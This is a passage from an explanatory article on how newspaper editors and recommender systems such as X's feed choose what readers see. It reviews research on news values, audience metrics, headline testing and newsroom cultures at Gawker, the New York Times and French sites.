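# Editorial judgment, engagement metrics and the alignment of recommender systems with reader welfare

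## How do editors and recommender systems choose what readers see?

Newspapers, news sites and social media feeds have far more material than anyone will read, so someone or something has to choose what to show. Gatekeeping is media researchers' term for deciding which items reach an audience, how prominently and for how long. For most of the twentieth century, editors did this using professional judgment. Recommender systems now do a large share of it. This software selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting the user's response to each one. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a review of the economics of news consumption, cites a 2026 survey of about 100,000 people online in 48 markets. In the previous week, 54% had used social or video networks for news, compared with roughly 50% each for television and news organisations' own sites.

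Recommender systems mostly learn from engagement, which is measured interaction such as clicks, time spent, shares and comments. It is much harder to record whether reading something benefited the reader. Newsrooms faced the same difficulty when they got live data on their readers, but they already had a working idea of what a good story was.

### Gatekeeping and news values

The social psychologist Kurt Lewin used the word "gatekeeper" for whoever decides what passes a given point in a channel. David Manning White, an American journalism researcher, applied Lewin's term to a newsroom in *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted 1964). During one week of February 1949, the wire editor of a morning paper in the Midwest kept every agency dispatch he did not use. "Mr. Gates", as White called him, had about 25 years in journalism and chose the national and international news for some 30,000 households.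 At one in the morning, after finishing his pages, he wrote on each rejected dispatch why he had turned it down.

The editor had used about a tenth of what came in. In his notes, he wrote "He's too Red" about one story and "Never use this" about another, on the Townsend Plan, a pension scheme he thought dubious. He told White that he disliked warm beer and Truman's economics, and that he was prejudiced against "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome".

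White concluded that the selection of news is highly subjective, but the three most common remarks in his counts about lack of space appear 543 times, while "propaganda" and the two "never use" notes appear 39 times in total. Timing also mattered a good deal. A story with a fair chance of the front page at half past seven might not be worth the remaining space at eleven. Lack of space does not explain why other stories were chosen, though, so White's conclusion still holds for that choice. The evidence is one editor's account of his own reasons, written hours after he made the decisions. Warren Breed's 1955 study, which *The roots of a sociology of news* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001) discusses alongside White's, shifted attention from the individual to how news organisations train reporters to follow policy.

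Journalists call on news values to explain such choices: the criteria by which they judge a story newsworthy, such as consequence, timeliness, conflict or closeness to the reader. The best-known list comes from two peace researchers in Oslo. Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, compared world events to radio stations all broadcasting at once, and asked which signals a listener turning the dial would stop at. Eight of their twelve factors follow from that picture. An event is likelier to become news if

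- its time-span fits the publication's rhythm,
- it is big enough,
- its meaning is clear,
- it is culturally close or otherwise relevant to the audience,
- it matches what people expect or want,
- it is, within those limits, surprising or rare,
- it continues a story already running,
- it balances the rest of the page.

They thought the other four were bound to culture and important at least in "the north-western corner of the world": elite nations, elite people, events that a named person can be said to have caused, and bad consequences.

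The first factor on Galtung and Ruge's list favors events that begin and end between two issues of a daily paper, such as a murder. A dam takes years to build, so the paper reports its inauguration but not its construction. Galtung and Ruge used the same difference in timing to explain why bad news is reported so readily, since a house takes months to build but can burn down in a night. They derived these ideas from the psychology of perception and acknowledged that they had no observations of journalists at work, though they tested some of their hypotheses on four Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Generations of students have since learned the list as a description of good news sense, but Galtung said in an article reposted by Transcend (2019) that the work was a warning, not a guide.

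In *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) studied what newspapers had printed. They took 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014 and coded each against ten news values they had listed in 2001. Bad news appeared in 442 of the stories, surprise in 345, entertainment in 332 and the power elite in 216 (one story can count several times). They also coded the 25 British news stories that people had shared most on Facebook and Twitter that year. Entertainment was the most common value, appearing in 17 of the 25, while the power elite appeared in only 3. That sample is tiny, and people sometimes share a story in order to denounce it, but the result led Harcup and O'Neill to add "shareability" to a revised list of fifteen values. The other additions were conflict, exclusivity, drama and arresting pictures or sound. On this account, a prediction of audience behaviour had become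 a criterion of newsworthiness by 2016. As Harcup and O'Neill acknowledge, coding printed stories cannot show why an editor chose them. It also cannot show whether the editor chose well.

### From circulation figures to dashboards

Mr. Gates told White that his readers were people of average intelligence with varied interests, and that they were entitled both to news that pleased them and to news that informed them. He had little means of checking whether he was right about them. Capozza and colleagues note that a print publisher knew how many copies it sold and roughly what sort of people bought them, but not which articles they bought the paper for. Some readers wrote letters, but they were not representative of the whole readership. Zeisler (2023), in *The Great Audience Experiment*, traces newspapers' efforts to learn more about their readers back to the beginnings of mass-media journalism.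 But Lamot and Van Aelst (2019), in *Beaten by Chartbeat?*, point out that this research was too infrequent to guide daily decisions. They cite the sociologist Herbert Gans's finding from the 1970s that most editors assumed the audience would be interested in what interested them. Columbia Journalism Review's *How journalists imagine their readers* adds that journalists drew their picture of the audience mainly from their own closest social circles.

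Print readers paid for the whole newspaper, so nobody could prove that revenue from the crossword was funding the foreign correspondent. This uncertainty made it easier to keep subsidising foreign reporting. Online, an outlet can collect advertising revenue article by article, and Capozza and colleagues argue that this weakens the case for using entertaining pieces to subsidise investigations.

Real-time dashboards spread from the mid-2000s. The most often named is Chartbeat, a commercial product. The Guardian built its own, Ophan, which began at an internal hack day in 2012. According to the Reuters Institute's *Editorial Analytics*, which draws on more than 30 interviews from late 2015 and early 2016, Ophan showed journalists page views, social shares and attention time for every article from the past two weeks, updated minute by minute. Staff could split the figures by country, device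 or the site a reader had come from, and could see whether colleagues had promoted the article on the homepage or on social media. More than a thousand Guardian employees used Ophan in a single month. Dashboards like these gave journalists audience metrics, which are numbers that record how readers behave, early enough to act on them.

The same technology made experiments easy to run. To test a headline, a site shows one version to some visitors and a second version to others, then shows everyone the version that drew clicks from a larger share of its viewers. Mary Hamilton, then the Guardian's executive editor for audience, said journalists could now "test out a gut instinct and see what happens".

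Suppose a reporter finds that a regional hospital has missed its waiting-time targets for the third year running. She files the story at 6:30 a.m. because readers arrive then (the Financial Times moved its deadlines away from the late evening for the same reason). The homepage editor picks it over a dozen agency pieces. It is local bad news that affects many people, so it meets criteria on every list of news values. The editor puts it second on the page, below a story about an argument in parliament.

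By eight the editor is testing two headlines, one about the targets and one about a patient who waited nineteen hours, and the one about the patient does better. By eleven the dashboard shows traffic falling, and she has to interpret the figures. A story near the top gets clicks partly because of its position, so the figures reflect her earlier decision to put it there as well as readers' interest. She can move the story down, change the picture, promote it on social media, or leave it where it is because she thinks people ought to know. At two the health minister responds, which makes it a running story, and it goes back up. In the evening it comes off the page. If she removes it because of its numbers and not because it has stopped mattering, that is what the journalism researcher Edson Tandoc named "de-selection". Mr. Gates never had to do this, because his page was final once it went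 to press.

### How a recommender system ranks

A recommender system also selects, places and removes items, usually without anyone checking the result before the user sees it. Computer scientists developed collaborative filtering, which infers what a person will value from the choices of similar people, in 1994. Google News began basing recommendations on readers' past clicks in 2007. This is personalisation, which means showing different readers different items, or the same items in a different order, based on data about each reader.

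The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of its code. PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* that a release in January 2026 left out the numbers that matter most. The company added them on 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). The steps below follow *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August code.

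First the system gathers candidates, a few thousand posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. It then predicts, for this user and each post, about sixty separate responses: the probability of a like, a reply, a copied link, a block, a report to the moderators, and also quantities such as seconds spent looking. Next it multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The documentation from X gives the rule in one line:

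score = Σ (weight × P(action))

P(action) is the predicted probability that the user will take that action, and Σ means the sum over all actions. The system then sorts the posts by score, keeps 50 and shows 35.

Take two posts and only three actions, with the August weights and invented probabilities:

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
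| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.077** | | **0.063** |

Post B, the argumentative one, would rank first on likes and replies alone, with a score of 0.18 against the other post's 0.10. But a 1-in-2,000 chance that this user will report it is enough to put it second.

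Reports have a weight of -234 and likes a weight of 0.5, which led people to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is wrong because the weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports the post has already received. Because reports are rare, their weight has to be large to have a noticeable effect on the score.

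Re-ranking follows the sum and adjusts the ranked list so that it also meets a second aim. In the August code, a second post by the same author kept 62.5% of its score and a third kept 43.75%, so that one busy account could not fill the feed. Mr. Gates said he also aimed for variety.

A model learns the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights and keep changing them. In 2023, according to a file discussed in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, a reply carried the weight of 54 likes; in August 2026 it carried the weight of ten. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in December, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. If the formula contains an equivalent of editorial judgment, it is in the choice of these weights. But every term is something the user might do, so the hospital story gets no points for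 being important unless its importance makes people click, reply or linger, or someone adds a term for it.

### What the numbers stand for

A click count is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that cannot be measured directly. The American Press Institute's *How to build a metrics-savvy newsroom* says that most digital metrics approximate what news organisations want to know, and do not show what readers think or feel about the news.

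Proxies such as clicks are often good enough, since people tend to click on things that interest them. Capozza and colleagues argue that where engagement follows welfare closely, better measurement helps readers by sparing them a search. But a measure tends to become a worse guide to a goal once it is used as a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. At first, a popular story is popular mostly because people want to read it. An outlet that rewards clicks then gives its staff a reason to find whatever raises them, and rewriting a headline takes much less work than improving the reporting. Headlines start to exaggerate what the articles contain. Clicks go up, but readers are no better served, and a high count becomes a less reliable sign that people want to read the story. An automated ranking can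 drift the same way without anyone intending it, because it promotes whatever scores well, regardless of the reason.

Whether editors and recommender systems serve readers well depends on what "good for readers" means. It can mean several things, including what readers choose and what they would endorse on reflection. A commuter who scrolls past a story about a hospital and opens one about a celebrity divorce has made a choice, and her click records it accurately. Later, she might wish she had read the hospital story, or she might stand by her choice. Economists describe the case where she regrets it as time-inconsistent preferences. Capozza and colleagues note that such preferences make clicks ambiguous evidence of what people want, even for a platform that sincerely tries to cater to its users.

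Or it can mean that the article benefits her, whatever she thinks of it. For example, she may learn enough to ask for a referral elsewhere. Reader welfare covers both this sense and the reflective one. It is how well off readers are as a result of what they read, measured by their own considered judgment or by outcomes such as knowledge. Reporting can also benefit people who never read it, as when a story embarrasses the hospital into hiring more staff and other patients get better care. This is called civic benefit, and it isn't recorded in any reader's click history.

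Newsrooms are a good place to see these meanings diverge, because editors held professional views about what readers needed before metrics arrived and could still overrule the metrics afterwards. Petre (2015), in *The Traffic Factories*, an ethnographic study of Chartbeat and two newsrooms that used metrics, found that Chartbeat designed the dashboard it sold to newsrooms to communicate deference to journalistic judgment. An editor who leaves the hospital story at the top while its traffic falls is exercising that judgment in public, and researchers can compare her choice with the placement that traffic alone would have produced. X's formula doesn't allow for this kind of case-by-case decision, because whoever sets the weights decides in advance for every post and every user.

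## How much do audience metrics change editors' choices?

An editor sees a story's clicks only after she has published it. They can then influence where she places it on the page, when she removes it and whether she commissions more on the same subject. They can influence selection only indirectly, through her memory of how similar stories did. It is useful to consider these decisions separately because the evidence on them differs in effect size and reliability.

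For a long time, most of the evidence on this question came from journalists' own accounts. Journalists who are proud of ignoring the ratings may understate how often they look at them, and those who want to seem modern may overstate it, so researchers began to record what editors did.

### Placing a story

Many news homepages carry a list of the most-viewed stories, so researchers can save the page at regular intervals and check whether stories that climb the list then move up or down the page. Lee, Lewis and Powers (2014), in *Audience Clicks and News Placement*, analysed data of this kind from three US newspapers' sites. They found that clicks affected where editors later placed a story, and that this influence grew during the day. Placement had no overall effect on later clicks.

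Their method is a time-lagged analysis. In simplified form it comes down to two equations:

position(t+1) = a × position(t) + b × popularity(t)

popularity(t+1) = c × popularity(t) + d × position(t)

Here t is one snapshot and t+1 is the next. A story at the top of the page now will probably be near the top at the next snapshot whatever readers do, and the terms with a and c allow for that. Then b measures the influence of popularity on position, and d measures the influence of position on popularity. Lee and colleagues found that b was stronger.

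The time lag rules out the later position causing the earlier clicks, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Suppose the health minister responds to the hospital story at two o'clock. Readers who hear about it on social media start clicking within minutes, while the editor needs half an hour to update the article and move it up. The clicks come before the move, so b is positive, even though she would have done the same without seeing her dashboard. The method also misses anything that happens between two snapshots. A story that jumps to the top of the page presumably picks up its extra clicks almost at once, which may be why Lee and colleagues found no lagged effect of placement on clicks.

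Clicks can affect placement without moving popular stories up. *On Metrics-Driven Homepages* (Zamith, 2016), a study of three newspapers, found that, overall, moving up one rank in popularity led to a fall of 0.15 of a rank in prominence. The effect was positive at one site, negative at another and absent at the third. Editors have a reason to move a popular story down, since they may assume that most visitors have already seen it.

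In a larger study of his own, Zamith saved the homepages of 14 big US newspapers every 15 minutes for 61 days in late 2014 and recorded which stories held the five most prominent positions and which were the five most viewed. At the median site, about a third of the prominent stories were ever among the most viewed, and only 22% got there before they left the prominent positions. For the rest, Zamith argues, popularity came too late to matter. That goes a little too far, because editors can also see on their dashboards which stories are doing badly, and you can't tell from a top-five list whether a missing story had few readers or was the sixth most viewed.

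He then tested the eight sites where at least a fifth of prominent stories had become popular in time. At three sites, popularity made no detectable difference to a story's position an hour later. At four it tended to push stories down slightly, and at the Wall Street Journal it pushed them up slightly at one point in the day's sequence. The largest estimate, at Cleveland's Plain Dealer, was a fall of 0.27 of a position for each rank gained. A story there that climbed from fifth to first on the most-viewed list would have dropped about one place on the homepage, while at most sites and most hours it would not have moved.

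### Removing a story

The effect on how long a story stays on the homepage is easier to see. In a 2014 study, Jonathan Bright and Tom Nicholls followed more than 40,000 articles on five British news sites and compared those on the "most read" list with the rest. According to Zamith, they found that articles on the list were on average 26% less likely to be removed from the homepage in the next 15 minutes. If the risk stays constant through the day, the expected stay is about a third longer, for example about eight hours instead of six.

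Bright and Nicholls found about the same effect for hard news (public affairs) and soft news (entertainment, lifestyle and personal interest). They also found a larger effect at the quality papers than at the tabloids, the reverse of what most people would guess. In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, they left open whether editors had given in to a new populism or had struck a balance between reader demand and news values.

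Zamith also looked at removal from the five prominent positions. Popular stories were less likely to be removed at seven of his eight sites, with the reduction in risk ranging from 22% at the Washington Post to 62% at the Star-Ledger in New Jersey. At the eighth, the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel, popular stories had a 21% higher risk of removal. Among stories on the list of popular stories, being first rather than fifth made very little difference.

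These results are compatible with the ones on placement, because an editor can move a well-read story from first place to third over the afternoon and take an unread one off the page altogether. The more serious problem is again a common cause, because readers and editors respond to some of the same qualities in a story. An election result would top the most-read list and stay up all day even in a newsroom without a dashboard. Neither study measured how important each story was, so some of the longer survival must reflect those qualities rather than the metrics. The true effect of the metrics on removal is probably smaller than 26%.

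The effect of metrics on editors' choices may also depend on the country. *Up or Out?* (Riemann and Ehrlich, 2025) summarises a 2019 book by the German communication researcher Mario Haim, who examined whether shares, comments and a place on the most-read list helped an article stay on the homepage. He found a relationship in US newsrooms and no comparable pattern in German ones. Homepage data can't explain such a difference. Explaining it requires asking journalists how they work, as Ben-Menachem (2026) did with 58 crime reporters in the United States for *Clickbait Crime News?*.

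### Following it up

Commissioning another article takes far more resources than moving a headline, so the influence of metrics would matter more here. Welbers and colleagues (2016), in *News selection criteria in the digital age*, followed five Dutch newspapers for six months and found that the subjects of the most-viewed articles were more likely to get further attention. According to Zamith, this held on the websites of three of the five. This study is also time-lagged and has the same weakness, because big stories would get both clicks and follow-up articles even if editors ignored the metrics.

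In a 2015 paper on a large Indian newspaper's website, Ananya Sen and Pinar Yildirim tried to get around this problem by using the weather. Yildirim explained the idea to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. More people go online on rainy days because they stay indoors, and fewer do during ordinary power cuts. Neither changes how important a news story is. If stories that break on wet days get more follow-up than similar stories that break on dry ones, the additional clicks are the likely reason. Economists call rain an instrument here because it changes the number of clicks and is assumed not to affect the editor's decision in any other way.

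Sen and Yildirim estimated that about 700 extra clicks led to about three more days of coverage, or roughly three more articles. That is a large response, if the estimate is right. It assumes that rain affects coverage only through clicks, but heavy rain makes news itself and may keep reporters at their desks. Yildirim used a story about Kim Kardashian to illustrate the effect, but the researchers found a statistically significant effect only for hard news, such as politics and business, and not for entertainment or sport.

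In *Social Media Influence Mainstream Media*, Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer (2022) used the same strategy on a much larger scale, with popularity on Twitter in place of a newspaper's own clicks. They collected about 70% of all tweets in French over a year, along with everything that 200 news outlets published online. Their reported results cover the first four months, which include 3,904 news events that began on Twitter before any outlet covered them. Outlets published 3.1% more articles about an event when it had 50% more tweets before the first article appeared.

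That figure is only a correlation. To isolate the effect of popularity, Cagé and colleagues used the fact that a well-connected user's tweet normally spreads widely, but spreads less if Twitter is busy with something else in that hour. They controlled for how well connected the user was and how busy the hour was, and used only the interaction of the two as their instrument. With this method, they estimated that 50% more tweets led to 17% more articles per outlet.

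The jump from 3.1% to 17% is a bit puzzling. If interesting stories attract both tweets and articles, the plain correlation should overstate Twitter's influence, and removing that bias should lower the estimate. Part of the explanation may be that the 3.1% describes events and the 17% describes single outlets, so they aren't quite the same quantity. The instrumental-variable estimate also applies to stories whose spread depended on luck, and editors may rely on Twitter most when they have little else to go on. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size.

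Cagé and colleagues also checked whether readers wanted the additional articles. They had no readership figures for individual articles, so they used Facebook shares as a rough measure of audience. They found no relationship between the part of a story's Twitter popularity that was due to luck and the audience for the coverage that followed. If the result holds, editors were mistaking Twitter activity for a sign of what their readers wanted. Twitter popularity had a larger effect on coverage at outlets with no paywall or a soft one than at those with stricter paywalls, and at outlets where more of the staff were active on Twitter. In a revised abstract, the researchers single out outlets that rely heavily on advertising.

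Outlets also differ in how they respond to their own social media metrics. In *Metrics in action*, Mukerjee, Yang and Peng (2023) sorted 2.2 million Facebook posts by 29 US outlets into topics and checked whether an outlet posted more on a topic after its earlier posts on it had drawn more reactions. Overall, outlets did. A handful of right-wing outlets responded most, and they did so on partisan politics rather than on entertainment, where critics of metrics usually expect the harm.

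### Two experiments on journalists

In an experiment, researchers can give the same story good numbers or bad ones, which they can't do when they study real homepages. Lamot and Van Aelst asked 136 political journalists in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, to imagine starting an afternoon shift in charge of their outlet's website and to rank five headlines by prominence. Most of the journalists also saw a copy of Chartbeat's homepage display, with traffic to each story rising, falling or flat. A control group saw no figures.

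All the journalists saw the same four headlines, on nuclear power, school standards, a rock festival and crowded prisons. The fifth varied by journalist. It was either hard news, on whether half of young unemployed people find a job within six months, or soft news, on whether the television show *De Mol* would return in 2019. It could be good or bad news, and its traffic could be rising or falling. Lamot and Van Aelst then converted the rankings so that 5 meant the top of the page and 1 the bottom.

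The fifth headline averaged 3.00 with rising traffic, 2.67 with no figures and 2.46 with falling traffic. Nearly all of this difference came from the television story, which averaged 2.52 when its traffic was rising, 1.64 with no figures and 1.38 when it was falling. The unemployment story's average barely changed. Neither experience nor how often a journalist saw metrics at work made a difference. The journalists also ranked bad news above good, and the traffic figures did not significantly change that.

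So metrics raised a soft story by almost a full place, though only to just below the middle of the page. This result is tentative. The control group had 27 people, split among four versions of the headline, so the 1.64 comes from about a dozen journalists. "Hard" and "soft" were each represented by one headline. The difference in how much metrics affected hard and soft stories was only just statistically significant, and it fell short of the usual threshold when Lamot and Van Aelst also controlled for experience and exposure to metrics.

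Riemann and Ehrlich studied removal, with three times as many people. In late 2023 they showed 412 journalists a mock-up of a publishing system during a Monday morning meeting. Most of the journalists were in Germany, and most of the rest were in Austria and Switzerland. The homepage had six articles, and the one outlined in red was always about coffee. The politics version was about a café named after Vladimir Putin, the culture version was about the decline of Italian espresso bars, and the service version was about the convenience of coffee capsules. (Service journalism gives readers practical help as consumers.) A traffic light showed the article's performance as below average, average or above average, and in a fourth condition there was no light. The three topics and four conditions made twelve groups, which is called a "3 × 4" design.

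Participants then rated statements such as "I would advocate for removing the article from the homepage" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average scores are below, with higher scores meaning more willingness to remove the article.

| Article | No figures | Below average | Average | Above average | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service | 2.91 | 3.69 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.23 |
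| Culture | 2.85 | 2.97 | 2.62 | 2.55 | 2.75 |
| Politics | 2.77 | 2.96 | 2.81 | 2.13 | 2.69 |
| **All** | **2.85** | **3.19** | **2.88** | **2.62** | **2.89** |

Metrics accounted for 4.6% of the variation in the answers that other factors didn't explain, and topic for 5.9%. The gap behind the 4.6%, between 3.19 and 2.62, is a little over half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen journalist who saw a red light will be keener to remove the article than one who saw a green light about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 if the light had no effect. An editor who sees a red light is therefore noticeably more likely to take the story down, though much of her decision can't be predicted from the light.

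Shares like these depend on which topics the experimenter picked, so 5.9% against 4.6% doesn't prove that topic generally matters more than metrics. In the Belgian experiment, metrics accounted for about 6%, close to the German figure, but the type of news accounted for 33%, because youth unemployment and a television series differ much more than two articles about coffee.

Riemann and Ehrlich see signs of a threshold, because the below-average and above-average groups differed significantly from each other while neither differed significantly from the average group. But the group means fall in nearly equal steps, from 3.19 to 2.88 to 2.62, which looks more like a straight line than a threshold. With about a hundred people in each group, steps of this size are hard to tell from chance.

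### Why the experiments disagree about topic

In Belgium the effect of metrics depended on the type of news. In the German experiment it did not differ significantly by type (p = 0.079, so a pattern this strong would turn up by chance about one time in thirteen). If anything, metrics moved the political article most, so the German result is not a weaker version of the Belgian one. The gap between bad and good numbers was 0.83 for the political article, on the Putin café, compared with 0.51 for the capsules and 0.42 for the espresso bars.

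The articles seem the most likely explanation. Riemann and Ehrlich deliberately chose subjects of moderate public relevance, so that no article would be strong enough to outweigh the metrics. But editors probably don't feel obliged to tell the public about a café with a provocative name, and if journalists protect hard news because they think people ought to know it, they had no such reason to protect this story. The unemployment headline was closer to hard news. The Belgian participants were also political journalists, who might be expected to defend political news.

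Riemann and Ehrlich offer another reason, from interviews with 15 journalists at 13 German media companies. Interviewees said that national outlets tended to keep socially important stories up even when their metrics were poor. Many local outlets instead removed national politics quickly, assuming readers would get it elsewhere, but kept stories about road closures and fires regardless of their metrics. These tendencies may cancel out in a sample that includes both kinds of newsroom.

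In the interviews, several journalists also described a practice that neither experiment could reproduce, which they called giving a topic a chance. They published a story on ordinary journalistic grounds and then watched the figures. An editor at a local outlet said that "you usually give the article about an hour at most". This was most common with public affairs stories that the newsroom covered out of a sense of obligation. A newsroom can therefore choose a story for its news value and remove it because of its metrics on the same morning. If the hospital story goes up at 6:30 with a dull headline and comes down at 7:30, hardly anyone will have seen it even though the newsroom covered it.

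An hour's clicks are a noisy measure of interest in a story, since they also depend on the headline, the position and who is awake. Some editors therefore take a story down and try it again at another time of day. Others look at where the readers come from. The head of one national homepage said he would remove an article that was doing very well through Google if nobody was clicking on it on the homepage, because he could use the space for something else. Removing it would lose few readers, since most were arriving through Google. Editors also tended to keep expensive work and their own newsroom's reporting, and they often disregarded the figures during events such as elections.

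In a survey experiment, the participant makes one decision about an invented page, with no managers, deadlines or rival stories breaking. The traffic light never changes, whereas real editors often react to a sudden rise or fall. Many participants don't run a homepage. Most of the Belgian sample were reporters, and Riemann and Ehrlich could not tell which of their participants had real authority over removals. When they asked how often people used metrics to take their own articles off the homepage, the average answer was 2.26 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), compared with 3.36 for placing articles.

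These omissions could bias the results in either direction. A traffic light next to an article draws attention to itself, which probably exaggerates its influence. Journalists who think they should be independent of clicks may understate that influence in a survey. Nobody in either study stood to gain or lose from the numbers, unlike the writers in experiments that pay for clicks.

### Where the influence is strongest

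Metrics have a fairly modest influence on a single decision about a story already on the page. They seldom lead editors to move a story more than one place. They have more influence on how long it stays, and editors in the interviews were also most willing to defer to the figures on this decision. The largest estimates are for follow-up coverage, but they also depend on the most assumptions.

The studies disagree about whether metrics favour soft news. Lamot and Van Aelst found the effect on a soft story, Sen and Yildirim found it on hard news, and Bright and Nicholls found it on both. These results may be compatible if metrics matter most where editors have no strong view. Few political journalists have firm convictions about where on a page to put the return of a television series, so traffic can decide its placement. Clicks can also help decide which political stories get a follow-up,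 because a newspaper always has more of them than its reporters can pursue, whereas a celebrity item may have nothing left to report. This explanation is a guess, but it also fits the elections that editors keep at the top regardless of traffic and the coffee articles that they have no strong view on. Money seems to matter too, since outlets that don't charge readers responded more strongly to Twitter.

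Selection remains the least measured of these decisions. Homepage studies start with published stories, and both experiments gave journalists a page that was already full. Saved homepages can't show that an editor turned down a reporter's idea about hospital waiting times because the last two such pieces did badly.

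## Why do the same metrics work differently in different newsrooms?

The New York Times and the blog network Gawker Media both subscribed to Chartbeat, an analytics tool. Gawker hung a screen over its reception desk that ranked the company's posts by how many people were reading them at that moment. Most Times reporters couldn't log in to Chartbeat. Petre, a sociologist who studied both companies and Chartbeat itself, concluded that the effect of an analytics tool depends on the organisation that uses it.

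She used ethnography, which means watching people at work and interviewing them, often over months or years. This can show how journalists interpret a metric, which homepage data can't, but it is much worse at showing what they would have published if they had never seen the metric.

### What Chartbeat was selling

From August 2013 to January 2014, Petre sat in on Chartbeat's internal meetings, product tests and client training, and conducted 22 interviews with 16 employees. The company gave her access on the condition that it could review her quotations and anecdotes. It removed two of the 29 she submitted and cut a line or phrase from three more.

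The top left corner of Chartbeat's dashboard showed engaged time (the average time people spent with the site's content) and recirculation (the share of visitors who went on to a second page). Chartbeat told clients that these figures, unlike page views, rewarded good journalism. But many clients cared most about a speedometer-like dial that showed how many people were on the site each second. When Petre asked whether engaged time made the product addictive for editors, an employee said he wished it did, but that editors watched the dial because they worried constantly about traffic.

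Chartbeat designed its product partly to flatter clients. Each client paid for a maximum number of simultaneous visitors, and the dial stopped rising at that number. One client with a limit of 2,000 said that when the dial read 1,999, her team liked to imagine that the true figure was 2,450 or 5,150. (Petre changed the numbers to protect the client but kept them in proportion.) Staff also softened bad news. When a graph showed that very few of a client's visitors went on to a second page, the trainer said this was because the landing page gave them so much to do.

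Chartbeat deferred to editors mostly by leaving features out of its dashboard. The dashboard didn't recommend what to publish or where to put it, because editors had resented a competitor's tool that did. Employees liked to retell a story about the digital editor of The Sun, a British tabloid, who said in 2013 that he had overruled such a tool when it recommended placing Katy Perry above the election of a new pope.

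Petre thought most of Chartbeat's staff sincerely believed that their metrics supported serious journalism. The staff also needed journalists to keep paying for the product. Both motives led to the same design, and neither gave Chartbeat much reason to find out whether readers were better off.

### Gawker and The New York Times

Petre gathered more evidence at Gawker than at the Times. At Gawker she held 30 interviews, mostly with writers and editors, and spent five days between February and July 2014 watching the group chats of two of its sites. At the Times she interviewed 20 people between 2011 and 2015 but could not observe the newsroom, so she relied more on what they told her.

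Gawker ranked its writers as well as their posts. A public leaderboard showed how many unique visitors (different people, each counted once) each writer had brought in over the past 30 days, with a green arrow for writers who were rising and a red one for those who were falling. Sites that beat their monthly growth targets received bonuses, which their editors could share out. The company also expected each writer to attract at least 1,000 unique visitors for every $20 of salary, so a writer on $5,000 a month needed 250,000 visitors a month. One site's editor described long, carefully considered pieces that drew only 10,000 in a day, enough to justify $200 of salary. He said he wouldn't give them up, but each one left him wondering how to make up the traffic.

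Staff at Gawker told Petre that they felt depressed or desperate when traffic was low. High traffic was exhilarating, but it didn't last, and it raised the next target. One writer discussed his numbers with his therapist. Yet many writers found hostile commenters more distressing than metrics, and some looked at their traffic for reassurance that they were good at their jobs. They also felt free because nobody made them write in a house style. Some who had left for more traditional employers came back. Petre points out that people who found the rankings unbearable were unlikely to apply or to stay.

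The rankings changed what people competed for. A writer at Jezebel, Gawker's feminist site, badly wanted to overtake Deadspin, its sports site, but took little interest in the traffic of other women's sites. She could see Deadspin's figures every day but had only rough estimates for the others.

Rankings also made it hard for Gawker to reward anything but traffic. Its founder, Nick Denton, wanted writers to spend more time talking to readers in the comments, and the company told them to join the discussion on at least 80% of their posts. Some said they could meet the target by replying "great point!" Gawker then added a bonus for good participation but had no formula for awarding it, and staff who had been judged by numbers for years doubted that it was fair. In early 2015 Denton announced that editors would judge the sites' work and set their bonuses, and that a selection of the best stories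 would replace the traffic chart on the wall. Petre was cautious about this because Denton had promised before to care less about traffic.

At the Times, editors could generally see metrics and reporters could not. One reason was that some editors feared reporters would start writing about celebrities. Petre thinks a bigger reason was the fear that reporters would misread the data, which were hard to interpret. One staff member asked whether the difference between 425,000 and 372,000 hits meant anything. Metrics also gave reporters grounds to challenge their editors. One editor complained that people whose stories topped the most-emailed list would ask him to put those stories on the home page.

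The same editor used metrics when they helped his case. To make reporters value the home page as well as the printed front page, he would tell them how many thousands of people had been reading their story at nine that morning. Another editor asked for a baseball blog's past traffic so that he could console a reporter who had to write for the blog during the World Series while two colleagues wrote for the paper. Reporters also found ways to see the data, such as looking over the shoulder of a web producer who had access. The restriction gave editors more control over how people interpreted metrics, but it didn't keep metrics out of the newsroom.

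Gawker was about a decade old, and the Times had a long print history and a family that held majority control. Any of these differences could explain why metrics mattered less at the Times, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap was due to the rules on access.

### New York and Paris

In *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing*, the sociologist Angèle Christin (2014) compared online newsrooms in the United States and France, drawing on more than 400 hours of observation at six publications and about a hundred interviews. Many writers told her that they didn't care about page views, but almost all of them checked whether they were on the list of the ten most-read articles. Others found ways around the pressure, such as writing a clickbait piece every five articles to "reset the scale".

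Christin's closest comparison is between two news sites she calls The Notebook, in New York, and LaPlace, in Paris. Stiglich (2021), reviewing Christin's 2020 book *Metrics at Work*, says that the comparison took five years and that both newsrooms used the same analytics software. Christin found that the Paris writers cared more about clicks, according to Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you*, even though the French state heavily subsidises news media. The Paris writers took clicks as a sign that they were shaping public debate, while the New York writers regarded them as a technical game that had little to do with their professional identity.

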